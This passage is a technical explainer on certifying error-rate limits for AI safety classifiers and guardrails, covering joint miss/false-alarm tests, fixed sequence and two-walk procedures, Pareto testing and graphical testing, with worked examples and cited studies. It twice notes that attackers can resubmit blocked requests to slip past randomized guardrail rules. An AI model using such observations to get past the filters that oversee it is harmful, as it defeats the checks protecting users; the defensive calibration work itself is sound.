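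### Why no testing method can improve the curve

If the curve doesn't pass through the rectangle, a more sophisticated statistical procedure won't help. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to decide between two explanations of the same observation.

Let f₁(s) be the density of scores among harmful inputs and f₀(s) the density among harmless ones. Consider the rule that flags an input when f₁(s)/f₀(s) ≥ c, and compare it with any other rule that sees only the score. Let a(s) be 1 where the ratio rule flags and 0 elsewhere, and let b(s) be the probability that the other rule flags. At every score,

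[a(s) − b(s)] × [f₁(s) − c f₀(s)] ≥ 0,

because a(s) = 1 wherever the second bracket is positive and a(s) = 0 wherever it is negative. Adding this up over all scores gives

(harm caught by the ratio rule − harm caught by the other) ≥ c × (false-alarm rate of the ratio rule − false-alarm rate of the other).

If the other rule catches at least as much harm, the left side is zero or negative, so the other rule's false-alarm rate must be at least as high.

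In the running example, f₁(s)/f₀(s) = exp(3s − 4.5), which rises with the score. Flagging inputs with high ratios is therefore the same as flagging inputs with scores above a threshold. No rule based on this score can miss at most 5% of harmful inputs while flagging fewer than 8.8% of harmless ones.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the lemma to guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. If the guardrail's decisions don't affect which inputs arrive, no rule, ensemble or wrapper can beat the best trade-off curve for the information the guardrail sees. Extra information can never make that curve worse, but it may not improve it at the point that matters to the operator. An operator whose limits can't both be met with the current information therefore needs a source of useful new information, such as a classifier that reads the earlier conversation or a second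 model that picks up different signs of harm.

The lemma still allows other rules to beat a plain threshold in some cases. If the ratio f₁/f₀ rises and then falls, the best rule flags a middle range of scores. Coarse scores are a more common case. Suppose a guard model returns only three severity levels, and its two usable thresholds give 2% misses with 20% false alarms and 8% misses with 4% false alarms. Tossing a fair coin for each input to choose between them gives 5% misses and 12% false alarms, which neither threshold achieves alone. Ray's frontier includes such randomized rules, but they are less safe because an attacker can resubmit a blocked request until a coin toss lets it through.

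### Testing one threshold against both limits

Suppose the operator has fixed one threshold t in advance. The null hypothesis is now "at least one limit is broken at t". With K misses among n harmful examples and F false alarms among m harmless ones, the two separate p-values are

p_miss = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ K) and p_fa = P(Bin(m, β) ≤ F).

The p-value for the joint null hypothesis is the larger of the two, p = max(p_miss, p_fa). Angelopoulos and colleagues state this result for any number of limits.

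To prove this, suppose the joint null hypothesis is true, so at least one limit is broken. If the miss limit is broken, p_miss is at most δ with probability at most δ, because it is a valid p-value. Since p is at most δ only when both p-values are, the probability that p is at most δ is also no more than δ. The same argument applies if the false-alarm limit is broken, and it holds however the two p-values are related.

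The operator can therefore run both tests at the full δ without a correction. The operator certifies nothing unless both tests pass, so a threshold that breaks a limit can be certified only if the test for that limit wrongly passes, which has probability at most δ. The previous section's 9.75% was the chance that at least one of two statements was wrong, because the operator always published both a threshold and a ceiling, each with a 5% chance of failing.

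Medical statisticians have long worked on the same problem. They judge a diagnostic test by its sensitivity (1 minus the miss rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate), and call the two "co-primary endpoints" when a study succeeds only if both are high enough. *A Multiple Testing Framework for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies with Co-Primary Endpoints* (Westphal, Zapf and Brannath, 2020) tests the joint null hypothesis that sensitivity or specificity is too low by comparing the smaller of two test statistics with a critical value, which is the same idea as taking the larger p-value.

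They also identify the case in which a false certificate is most likely, which is when one rate lies exactly at its limit and the other error never occurs. The test for the other error then always passes and gives no protection, so the chance of a false certificate is the full δ. If both rates lie exactly at their limits, two independent tests at 5% both pass only about 0.25% of the time. Because the operator doesn't know which case applies, this lower figure doesn't justify relaxing the tests.

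### What the second limit costs

The price of the joint test is power, i.e. the chance of certifying a threshold that really is good. Both tests have to succeed, and because the harmful and harmless samples are independent, their chances multiply. In the running example with β = 15% and 1,000 examples of each kind, a threshold passes with at most 38 misses and at most 131 false alarms:

| Threshold fixed in advance | True miss rate | True false-alarm rate | Chance of passing the miss test | Chance of passing the false-alarm test | Chance of passing both |
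|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 96% | 35% | 34% |
| 1.17 | 3.4% | 12.1% | 81% | 85% | 68% |
| 1.25 | 4.0% | 10.6% | 41% | over 99% | 41% |
| 1.30 | 4.5% | 9.7% | 18% | over 99% | 18% |

All four thresholds meet both limits, but only those near the middle of the permitted range have enough margin on both sides to pass most of the time. With β = 15%, 1,000 examples of each are usually enough if the operator tests a threshold near 1.17.

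With β = 10% the permitted range shrinks to 1.28–1.36. At 1.32, near its middle, the true miss rate is 4.65% and the true false-alarm rate 9.34%. The margins are only 0.35 and 0.66 percentage points. For a true rate r and a limit α, the sample needed for 80% power at δ = 5% is approximately

n = {[1.645 √(α(1 − α)) + 0.842 √(r(1 − r))] / (α − r)}²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal values for 5% and 80%. The same formula with β in place of α gives the harmless sample. Allowing a little extra for the exact binomial test, the operator needs roughly 24,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless examples. With 80% power on each test, the chance of passing both is still only about 64%. Raising that to 80% would take about 31,000 and 17,000.

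The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the sample. Improving the classifier slightly may well be easier than collecting 24,000 examples of real harm.

### Why fixed sequence testing fails from either end

In practice the operator doesn't know where the permitted range lies and has to search for it. Fixed sequence testing, which worked so well for the miss limit alone, fails when applied to the joint p-value. For a typical sample with β = 15%, the p-values are:

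| Threshold | Misses | p_miss | False alarms | p_fa | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 | 0.001% | 159 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.1 | 29 | 0.07% | 136 | 12% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 36 | 2.1% | 115 | 0.08% | 2.1% |
| 1.3 | 45 | 26% | 97 | below 0.01% | 26% |
| 1.4 | 55 | 79% | 81 | below 0.01% | 79% |

The lowest threshold flags everything, so p_fa is 1, and the highest flags nothing, so p_miss is 1. A walk that tests both limits together and starts from either end therefore fails its first test and certifies nothing, even with a very good classifier and a large calibration set. The operator has to start in the middle or test the two limits in separate walks.

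### One candidate chosen on separate data

The simplest remedy is to set some labelled data aside, use it to pick one promising threshold, and then test that threshold once on the remaining data at the full δ. The joint test is valid without correction because the remaining data was not used to choose the threshold. The data set aside could instead be used to choose the order in which to test several settings. Westphal and colleagues cite a trial of IDx-DR, a device that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, as a successful case. The trial evaluated a single model on 900 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration then permitted the device's sale.

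A common way to choose the candidate is the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, or equivalently the lowest sum of the two error rates. *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses it to set the "optimal" thresholds of its guardrail classifiers. But the index doesn't take the operator's limits into account. In the running example it selects 1.5, where both error rates are 6.7%, so the threshold exceeds a 5% miss limit however large β is. The operator should instead choose the threshold that looks most likely to pass both tests.

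The operator also can't skip the separate data and correct for the choice afterwards with an ordinary confidence region. *Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a joint region for the two rates when the same data also determine the cut-off. The two estimates are then dependent, because the cut-off depends on data from both groups. The region accounts for this dependence, but only in large samples and with an assumed form for the ratio of the two densities. It also describes the rates at the best cut-off in the population, which differs somewhat from the estimated cut-off that an operator would deploy, so it doesn't certify the deployed threshold.

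An operator who tests only one candidate can't recover from a bad choice. In the running example, choosing 1.30 instead of 1.17 from the first data set lowers the chance of certification from 68% to 18%, and trying a second threshold after the first has failed would break the guarantee. This is Westphal and colleagues' main argument for taking several candidates into the final evaluation.

### Several starting points

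Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a version of fixed sequence testing for cases where the p-value dips in the middle of the threshold range. The operator fixes J starting points in advance, for instance 20 evenly spaced thresholds. From each starting point, the operator separately tests every threshold in increasing order at level δ/J until the first failure. The certified set contains every threshold certified from any starting point.

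By the earlier argument for a single walk, each of the J walks has probability at most δ/J of certifying a threshold that breaks a limit. The chance that any of them does so is therefore at most δ.

The starting points must be close enough together that at least one falls in the permitted range, but each extra one makes every test stricter. With 20 starting points between 0 and 3 in the running example, two fall in the permitted range for β = 15%, which is 1.04 to 1.36. But each test is then run at the 0.25% level and allows only 31 misses and 118 false alarms in 1,000, so in a typical sample no threshold meets both limits.

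Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the approach on 5,000 simulated examples, with 1,000 candidate settings between 0 and 1. The error rate was V-shaped and dipped below the limit in the centre. With an error limit of 0.2, fixed sequence testing and a Bonferroni correction both certified settings up to 0.56. Taking the largest setting with an observed error below the limit gave 0.73, but without any guarantee. With a limit of 0.1, neither testing method certified any setting. Several starting points are most useful when the operator knows only that neighbouring settings have similar error rates.

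### Two walks, one for each error rate

With a single threshold the operator knows much more, because each error rate moves in only one direction. The third remedy uses this fact.

1. Starting from the lowest threshold, the operator walks upwards and tests only the miss limit, at level δ/2. This certifies every threshold up to some value U.
2. Starting from the highest threshold, the operator walks downwards and tests only the false-alarm limit, also at δ/2. This certifies every threshold down to some value L.
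3. The operator keeps the thresholds that both walks certified, which are those from L to U. If L is above U, there are none.

Each walk begins where its own error rate is lowest, so neither fails at the start.

The guarantee follows from the result for a single limit. The first walk certifies a threshold that breaks the miss limit with probability at most δ/2, and the second certifies one that breaks the false-alarm limit with probability at most δ/2. The probability that at least one of them breaks its limit is therefore at most δ. If neither does, every threshold in the overlap meets both limits, so the operator can use the same data to choose any of them, such as the highest to minimize false alarms or the lowest to minimize misses.

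Here δ must be split between the two walks, although testing one threshold against both limits required no split. A set of thresholds can be wrong at either end, because its highest threshold may break the miss limit and its lowest may break the false-alarm limit. If each walk ran at the full 5% and the permitted range were wide, these two errors would rarely occur together, so the set would contain a bad threshold in almost 10% of cases.

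Like the umbrella rule, the procedure only requires counting. U is the threshold that the umbrella rule gives at level δ/2. Since the false-alarm count can only fall as the threshold rises, the overlap contains a threshold whenever U passes the false-alarm test. An operator can set the threshold from the harmful scores and then check whether the ceiling on false alarms is within β.

In the running example with β = 15%, the miss walk allows 36 misses and the false-alarm walk allows 127 false alarms. On a typical sample, the method certifies thresholds from about 1.14 to 1.21. The walks overlap in about 78% of calibration sets, compared with 68% for the best single threshold, which an operator could find only by luck or with more data. The two-walk method is therefore the natural default for one score with two limits. With β = 10% and 24,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless examples, the success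 rate is again about 78%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a related method for a model with two thresholds. It allots δ/2 to a walk that sets the first threshold, then starts a second walk to find the other.

### Certified, shown impossible or undecided

If the two walks don't overlap, either the classifier can't meet both limits or the calibration set is too small to show that it can. The operator should respond differently in each case, and reversing the tests can sometimes distinguish the two cases.

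If both true error rates exceed their limits at some threshold u, then no threshold meets both limits. Any threshold above u misses at least as many harmful inputs as u does, so it also exceeds the miss limit. Any threshold below u flags at least as many harmless inputs, so it also exceeds the false-alarm limit.

The reversed p-values are

q_miss = P(Bin(n, α) ≥ K) and q_fa = P(Bin(m, β) ≥ F),

which are small when there are too many errors for the limit to be plausible. If the operator fixed u in advance, both reversed tests can run at the full δ, by the same argument as for the larger p-value. If the operator searches for u in the data, each runs at δ/2. In the running example with α = β = 5%, the operator can declare the limits incompatible on finding any threshold with at least 65 misses and at least 65 false alarms.

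The chance that this search wrongly declares the limits incompatible is at most 5%. To see why, suppose that some threshold t₀ meets both limits. If the operator's u is at or below t₀, then t₀ must have at least 65 misses too, because misses never fall as the threshold rises. Since t₀'s true miss rate is at most 5%, the probability of that many misses is below 2.5%. If u is above t₀, then t₀ must have at least 65 false alarms, which also has a probability below 2.5%. Adding the two probabilities gives the 5% bound.

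With 1,000 examples of each kind and α = δ = 5%, the two-walk method and the search for an impossible case give the following outcomes:

| False-alarm limit β | Does a permitted threshold exist? | Certified | Shown impossible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no | below 0.1% | 65% | 35% |
| 10% | yes, from 1.28 to 1.36 | 2% | below 0.1% | 98% |
| 15% | yes, from 1.04 to 1.36 | 78% | below 0.1% | 22% |

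(The certificate and the impossibility claim each have their own failure probability of 5%. An operator who wants at most 5% for both claims together has to divide δ again.)

More calibration data may settle an undecided result. If no threshold can meet both limits, the operator has to relax a limit, improve the classifier or change the decision, for example by adding a second threshold and having a person review inputs that score between the two. *MultiRisk* (2025) covers problems with several limits and thresholds, including losses that respond in opposite directions to two thresholds.

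At β = 10%, only 2% of calibration sets produce a certificate. If the operator deploys U, nearly half of those certificates are for a threshold that breaks one of the limits, because with so little data the walks overlap mainly when the sample is misleading. The guarantee still holds because it allows false certificates in up to 5% of all calibration sets, including those that certify nothing, and only about 1% produce one. At β = 15%, where certification is common, fewer than 3% of the certificates are wrong. This is a reason to estimate the power before collecting the data, and to be cautious about a certificate that was unlikely to be issued.

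### Many diagnostic rules with two endpoints

With several classifiers, each with several thresholds, the candidates no longer form a single sequence in which one error rate rises as the other falls. The operator can still compute the larger of each candidate's two p-values, but also needs to correct for the number of candidates.

Westphal and Zapf (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons*, work through an example with 569 images of cells from breast tissue, 212 from cancers and 357 from harmless masses. They apply five thresholds to each of three measurements of the cell nuclei (the most extreme area, compactness and concavity), which gives 15 rules. A rule passes if the study shows a sensitivity above 90% (a miss rate below 10%) and a specificity above 70% (a false-alarm rate below 30%).

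Only one of the 15 rules passes, the one that classifies a sample as cancerous if its largest nucleus exceeds 700 square micrometres. Its estimated miss rate is 4.0% and its estimated false-alarm rate is 19.4%. After correction for testing 15 rules, the upper bounds are 7.9% and 25.4%, both within the limits. Other rules have a lower estimate for one of the two rates, but none meets both limits.

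Westphal and Zapf use a bootstrap for the correction, which resamples the patients many times to estimate how strongly the rules' results are correlated. The choice of method hardly matters for this rule, because it also passes a Bonferroni correction, which for 15 rules at δ = 5% requires p-values below 0.33%. A miss rate of 4.0% corresponds to 8 or 9 missed cancers, which gives an exact binomial p-value below 0.2%, and the p-value for false alarms is far smaller.

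The choice does matter in the paper's second example, which tests 25 combinations of risk model and threshold on only 71 cancers and 119 harmless samples. Four combinations pass, all at the lowest threshold, so the analyst can deploy the simplest of the four models. The weaker ones apparently missed one of the 71 cancers. The exact p-value for one miss is 0.5%, so they would fail a Bonferroni correction for 25 candidates, which requires 0.2%.

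Each candidate needs only one joint test of both limits, so a Bonferroni correction for m candidates runs each test at δ/m. Confidence intervals that hold for both rates of every candidate require δ/(2m) instead, because there are 2m separate claims. Westphal and Zapf show the difference on an invented data set with 30 cases, 90 controls and four diagnostic tests. One of the four passes with the bounds meant for the joint decision, but none passes with the wider confidence regions.

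In their simulations of ten diagnostic tests in the least favourable case, the family-wise error without correction was 20% or more, against a target of 2.5%. With a Bonferroni correction, it still reached 10% with 100 people in the study and about 5% with 800 or more. The corrected error exceeded the target because the test statistics relied on a normal approximation, which is poor for small groups and for rates close to 0 or 1. Exact binomial p-values don't have this problem. In a more realistic simulation, the family-wise error stayed below 0.5% for nearly all sample sizes, so the worst case may be rare, but an operator can't count on that.

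Guardrails that return only "block" or "allow" lead to the same kind of problem. They have no score and so no threshold. An operator who uses a general-purpose language model this way controls it through the written instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, generate N candidate instructions and test each at level δ/N to certify that its miss rate is within α. They keep the certified instruction that lets through the most harmless requests. If none passes, the method returns no instruction.

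For false alarms, Jawad and colleagues guarantee only that the chosen instruction lets through nearly as many harmless requests as the best certified one, and they give this guarantee its own failure probability. With 20 instructions, 1,000 harmless examples and a 5% failure probability, the guaranteed gap is at most 11.6 percentage points. They set no fixed limit on false alarms, so the chosen instruction can still block a third of harmless requests if the other certified instructions are no better. An operator who needs a fixed limit can replace the miss test in their method with the joint test, still at δ/N.

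## Choosing several thresholds together with Pareto testing

Many safety systems have more than one threshold. A provider may run a small, fast filter on all traffic and pass only the suspicious part to a larger, slower classifier, so each stage needs a threshold. A classifier that scores weapons, fraud and self-harm separately needs a threshold for each category. An operator may also set two thresholds on one score, blocking everything above the higher one and sending whatever falls between them to a reviewer.

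A setting is one choice of value for every threshold. The number of settings grows very quickly. Ten categories with 20 candidate thresholds each give 20¹⁰ settings, or about ten trillion.

The block-and-review system needs no new method. Its lower threshold alone determines how many harmful inputs pass unchecked, and its higher threshold alone determines how many harmless inputs it blocks, so the operator can run a separate walk for each at δ/2. In the running example, suppose at most 5% of harmful inputs may pass unchecked and at most 1% of harmless ones may be blocked. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the tests allow 36 misses and 3 wrongful blocks, and the typical thresholds are 1.21 and 2.68. The system then blocks 63% of harmful inputs and sends another 34% to the reviewer, along with about 11% of harmless inputs.

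A two-stage system is harder, because each threshold affects both error rates.

### A cheap filter before a stronger classifier

Let the stronger classifier be the one from the running example. The cheap filter separates the groups less well, with a mean score of 0 for harmless inputs and 2 for harmful ones, again with unit spread. Assume that the two scores are independent within each group. The system flags an input only if the filter's score is at least a and the stronger classifier's score is at least b, so

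miss rate = 1 − Φ(2 − a) × Φ(3 − b), false-alarm rate = Φ(−a) × Φ(−b).

Independence is an optimistic assumption, since real classifiers often fail on the same inputs. Under this assumption, the filter adds new information, and the best pair of thresholds with 5% misses has 6.6% false alarms, compared with 8.8% for the stronger classifier alone.

Here are 16 settings, each with its miss rate followed by its false-alarm rate:

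| Filter threshold a | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% / 42.1% | 0.8% / 26.0% | 2.4% / 13.3% | 6.8% / 5.6% |
| −0.5 | *0.8% / 34.6%* | 1.2% / 21.3% | 2.9% / 11.0% | 7.3% / 4.6% |
| 0 | *2.4% / 25.0%* | *2.9% / 15.4%* | 4.5% / 7.9% | 8.8% / 3.3% |
| 0.5 | *6.8% / 15.4%* | *7.3% / 9.5%* | *8.8% / 4.9%* | 12.9% / 2.1% |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For instance, a = −0.5 with b = 1 has the same miss rate as a = 0 with b = 0.5, but 11.0% false alarms instead of 15.4%. An operator who cares only about these two rates has no reason to choose the second setting. Italics mark the six dominated settings, and the other ten form the Pareto frontier. On a finer grid, a larger share of the settings is dominated, because the settings fill an area while the frontier stays close to a curve.

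There is also no natural order in which to test the settings. Raising either threshold increases misses, so the top left corner is the safest place to start, but many paths lead away from it. Take a miss limit of 5% and a typical sample of 1,000 harmful examples, with 38 misses allowed:

- An operator who raises the filter threshold first certifies three settings and fails at a = 0.5. The best certified setting has 25.0% false alarms.
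- An operator who raises the stronger classifier's threshold first gets 13.3%.
- An operator who alternates, starting with the stronger classifier, gets 11.0%.

All three orders are valid if the operator fixes them in advance, but nothing in the structure of the problem reveals which is best.

### Pareto testing step by step

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, proposed learning both the candidates and their order from part of the calibration data. The procedure has five steps.

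1. The operator splits the calibration set at random into a selection part and a testing part.
2. On the selection part, the operator estimates every objective for the settings under consideration and keeps those on the estimated Pareto frontier. The objectives include the rates with a limit and the quantities that the operator merely wants to be low, such as computing cost.
3. Still on the selection part, the operator computes a p-value for each remaining setting (the largest of its p-values if there are several limits) and sorts the settings from the lowest p-value to the highest.
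4. On the testing part, the operator runs fixed sequence testing in that order, each test at the full δ, and stops at the first failure.
5. Among the certified settings, the operator chooses by the objectives that have no limit. If there are several of these, the result may be a menu of trade-offs.

In the two-stage example with a miss limit of 5%, each part contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples. Suppose the selection part yields the true frontier in the true order. In a typical testing part, where 16 misses are allowed, the walk goes as follows:

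| Order | a | b | Misses in 500 | p-value | Result | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | below 0.001% | certified | 42.1% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 4 | below 0.001% | certified | 26.0% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | below 0.001% | certified | 21.3% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 12 | 0.3% | certified | 13.3% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 14 | 1.1% | certified | 11.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 31% | stop | 7.9% |

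The operator ends at the best of the three hand-made results without having had to guess the path.

Step 2 doesn't require a full grid. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also ran an off-the-shelf optimizer that searches for the Pareto frontier directly, and got reasonable results after only 50 evaluations. With ten trillion settings, this kind of search is the only option.

Removing dominated settings tends to eliminate fewer of them as the number of objectives grows. Suppose the operator also wants to limit the load on the stronger classifier, which receives 84% of harmless inputs at a = −1 but 50% at a = 0. Each italicized setting in the table has a lower load than every setting that beats it on the two error rates, so none of the 16 is dominated any longer and step 2 removes nothing.

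### Why the search doesn't break the guarantee

The proof treats the selection part as given, which fixes the list of settings and its order. The testing part is independent of the selection part, so for any setting that breaks a limit, the chance that its p-value on the testing part is δ or less is still at most δ.

The chance of certifying any bad setting is then at most δ, by the earlier argument for fixed sequence testing. This holds whatever list the selection part produced, so it also holds on average over all possible selection parts.

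The operator can use the selection part in any way, including searching it a thousand times, studying individual errors or dropping settings on a hunch. A badly estimated frontier makes the result less useful, but the certificate remains valid.

The two parts must be independent, and a random split of rows may not achieve this. If ten rewordings of one harmful request are spread across both parts, the testing order already reflects what the testing part contains. The operator should instead split by original request and account for any rewordings that remain within the testing part.

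*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) deals with the same problem in deciding whether to release or withhold a language model's answer. Its data have an average of 4.74 answers per question, and errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.45. The paper therefore tests only orders chosen without using any question in the calibration data. At its main error limit, two orders learned from other data certified a policy in 23 and 22 of 300 trials, whereas a Bonferroni correction certified none. A good order evidently helps, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence, and at a limit of 0.5% no order certified any policy.

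### What removing dominated settings adds

Angelopoulos and colleagues had already proposed learning an order from separate data, in a method called split fixed sequence testing. The operator chooses a series of target values between 0 and 1 and, for each target, uses the selection part of the data to find the setting whose p-values for all the limits are closest to that target. The operator then applies fixed sequence testing to these settings, in order, on the rest of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method for an image model with three thresholds, 6,250 settings and three limits, where no hand-made order was obviously right.

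Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues compare their method with a simple form of this idea, which sorts all settings by estimated p-value. This order does not account for objectives that have no set limit, so it can put many inefficient settings with similar error rates ahead of a good one.

Pareto testing gains its advantage in fixed sequence testing by avoiding tests that could stop the procedure early. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* attributes the advantage to the smaller number of hypotheses. That would fully explain it under a Bonferroni correction, but fixed sequence testing runs every test at the full δ however long the list is.

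In the two-stage example, the setting a = −0.5, b = 1 passes its test in 72% of samples of 500 harmful inputs. The four settings before it in the table also pass in those samples, because each has lower or equal thresholds and so never misses more. The dominated setting a = 0, b = 0.5 has the same true miss rate but misses some different inputs. If it is tested first, both must pass, and the chance of certifying the better setting falls to 57%.

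### With one threshold, only the order remains

For a single threshold with the two error rates as objectives, Pareto testing has nothing to remove. A higher threshold means more misses and fewer false alarms, so neither of two thresholds can beat the other on both rates. (In a finite sample, two thresholds may have equal misses and different false alarms, but this only removes near-duplicates.)

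Only the learned order remains, and whether it helps depends on the limits. If only the miss rate has a limit, sorting by p-value puts the thresholds in increasing order. The operator already knew that order and didn't need to use data to learn it.

When both rates are limited, the learned order starts in the middle of the range, where both limits have some margin. A joint test that starts from either end would fail immediately. If the operator has no preference among thresholds that meet both limits, only the first test matters, and the method amounts to choosing one candidate on separate data. The two-walk method is preferable in this case because it doesn't require splitting the data. *MultiRisk* similarly notes that Pareto testing reduces to Learn-then-Test in the problem it studies.

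### Mixing certified settings at random

If several settings are certified, the operator can choose among them at random for each input. If the system uses setting j with probability wⱼ, its miss rate is the weighted average Σ wⱼ × (miss rate of setting j), which can't exceed the highest miss rate among those settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified settings are within the limit, and so is every mixture of them. The same holds for any other rate that has a limit, and the operator can change the weights later without a new test.

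A mixture can help match a fixed capacity. Suppose the stronger classifier can handle 60% of traffic, and the operator has certified both a = −0.5, b = 1, which sends on 69% of harmless inputs, and a = 0, b = 0.5, which sends on 50%. Choosing between the two at random with equal probability sends on about 60% and gives 13.2% false alarms. As with any randomized rule, attackers can exploit a mixture by resubmitting blocked requests.

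### Error rates within a group

Sometimes a limit applies only to part of the data, for example to the miss rate among weapons requests. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues turn such a conditional rate into an ordinary average. Let G be the group and L the loss for an example, here 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Examples in G keep their loss, and every other example receives a loss of exactly α. If P(G) is the share of examples in the group, the average of the new loss is

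P(G) × E[L | G] + (1 − P(G)) × α.

This is at most α exactly when P(G) × (E[L | G] − α) ≤ 0, that is, when the average loss within the group is at most α.

With the device, every limit applies to an average over the whole calibration set. If all groups have the same limit, the device also simplifies the search for the frontier. The group with the highest average has the highest p-value, so that average can replace a separate objective for each group.

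This device can waste much of the evidence when errors are yes-or-no. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful examples, of which 100 are weapons requests, and the classifier misses two of those 100. The exact binomial test on the 100 examples gives p = 11.8% for a 5% limit. The device assigns a loss of 0.05 to each of the other 900 examples, so the average loss is (2 + 900 × 0.05)/1,000 = 4.7%, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 91%. The 900 constant values bring the average close to the limit, and the p-value calculation doesn't use the fact that they don't vary. A safety team with a separate limit for each category should normally run the exact test on each category's own examples. It can still combine the results by taking the maximum p-value.

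Either approach fails if the group is empty. The most cautious threshold can leave it empty, which makes that threshold a very bad place to start testing a conditional rate. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care and limits the error rate among those it suppresses. In 15 of 18 runs, the lowest of 59 thresholds suppressed no alarms, so there was no evidence about the error rate and the exact upper bound was 100%. Testing the thresholds in ascending order therefore stopped at the first one. An earlier version of the system used that order and certified nothing in 45 attempts, although the later version found acceptable thresholds further up the range.

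### Spreading the error budget over a graph

Sequential graphical testing uses all the calibration data for testing and relies on a structure that the operator draws in advance. Each setting starts with a share δᵢ of the total failure probability, and weighted arrows connect the settings. The operator tests each setting at its current share. When setting i passes, its share flows along the arrows, so a remaining setting j gains δᵢ × gᵢⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j. The procedure then reroutes the arrows around i:

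new gₖⱼ = (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢ gᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢ gᵢₖ).

Fixed sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with the whole δ and each setting passes all of it on to the next.

The guarantee holds because only good settings have passed before the first bad one does. Each pass can only increase the shares of the remaining settings, so at that point the bad settings' shares are no larger than they would be if every good setting had passed. Even then they would add up to at most δ, so the chance that any bad setting passes is at most δ.

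One graph that Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest for two thresholds starts with the whole δ in the safest corner of the grid and spreads it evenly outward. In the two-stage example, the four settings on the diagonal can each receive 1.25%. At this level, a setting passes with at most 34 misses in 1,000, and the setting a = −0.5, b = 1 passes in about 86% of samples, compared with 72% for Pareto testing, which tests on only half of the data.

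The graph is the better choice on a grid this small, but on a grid with 100 values per threshold, each diagonal setting would get only 0.05%. The operator also has to design the graph by hand, which becomes difficult with three or more thresholds that all affect several rates.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried these graphs on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The first threshold decided whether an image looked too unfamiliar to classify. If not, the classifier returned a set of possible classes, and the second threshold determined the size of that set. The classifier could reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and at most 1% of the sets it returned could omit the true class. The failure probability was set at 10%.

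The grid had about a million pairs of thresholds, so a Bonferroni correction would have tested each pair at a level of 0.00001%. With 8,000 calibration images, the thresholds chosen by graphical testing exceeded the limits in 10% of 1,000 random splits, exactly the rate allowed. The detector also rejected over 99% of 10,000 photographs from a different collection, but the certificate doesn't cover that result because both limits concern only ordinary images. Similarly, the operator of a safety system that sends unfamiliar requests to a reviewer could certify how often it sends ordinary requests by mistake, but not how reliably it recognizes a new kind of attack.

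### The original experiments

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested their method on speeding up BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They added three ways to save computation: dropping unimportant words from the input, stopping at an early layer, and switching off some of the components within each layer. Each had its own threshold, with 20, 18 and 18 possible values, which gives 6,480 settings. They aimed to minimize computation while limiting the loss of accuracy relative to the full model. The limits ranged from 2.5 to 20 percentage points, with δ = 10%.

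The five tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), sorting news by topic (AG News), matching questions to answers (QNLI), recognizing duplicate questions (QQP) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The calibration sets had between 3,400 and 10,000 examples, and most results are averages over 50 to 100 random splits.

In the main comparison, Pareto testing had the lowest cost of the three methods with a guarantee, on every task and at every limit. A further comparison measures how many times fewer arithmetic operations the faster model needs. With an accuracy limit of 5 points, the results over ten splits were:

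| Task | Graphical testing | Split fixed sequence testing | Pareto testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.89 | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| IMDB | 4.45 | 1.99 | 4.82 |
| QNLI | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| QQP | 2.16 | 2.15 | 2.18 |

Pareto testing's gain over sorting by p-value alone is large for IMDB and tiny for QQP. At a limit of 2.5 points, graphical testing did slightly better on QNLI and QQP. When the researchers reversed the problem, limiting cost and minimizing the loss of accuracy, the three methods did about equally well. The benefit seems to depend on how many settings have similar accuracy but different costs.

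Two other methods had no valid correction. One chose the setting that needed the least computation among those whose observed loss was within the limit, and the other tested every setting at the full δ. On QNLI, both exceeded the accuracy limit in more than the permitted 10% of 100 splits, while all the methods with a guarantee stayed below 10%. The guarantee required only a little more computation here than the settings chosen by the invalid methods.

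These experiments leave most questions about safety classifiers open. Every test set came from the same collection as its calibration set, so the sampling assumption held by design. No attacker was trying to evade the model. The calibration sets were also far larger than many collections of real harmful examples. An operator who has 300 harmful examples and reserves half for testing can test on only 150, too few to certify a miss limit of 1% even if the classifier misses none of them.

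The certified quantity also differs from a miss rate because it counts only cases where the full model was right and the faster one was wrong. For a guard model, a similar certificate could guarantee that a faster version misses at most 5 percentage points more harm than the slow one, but it would not limit how much harm the slow one misses.

### Locating an unknown number of speakers

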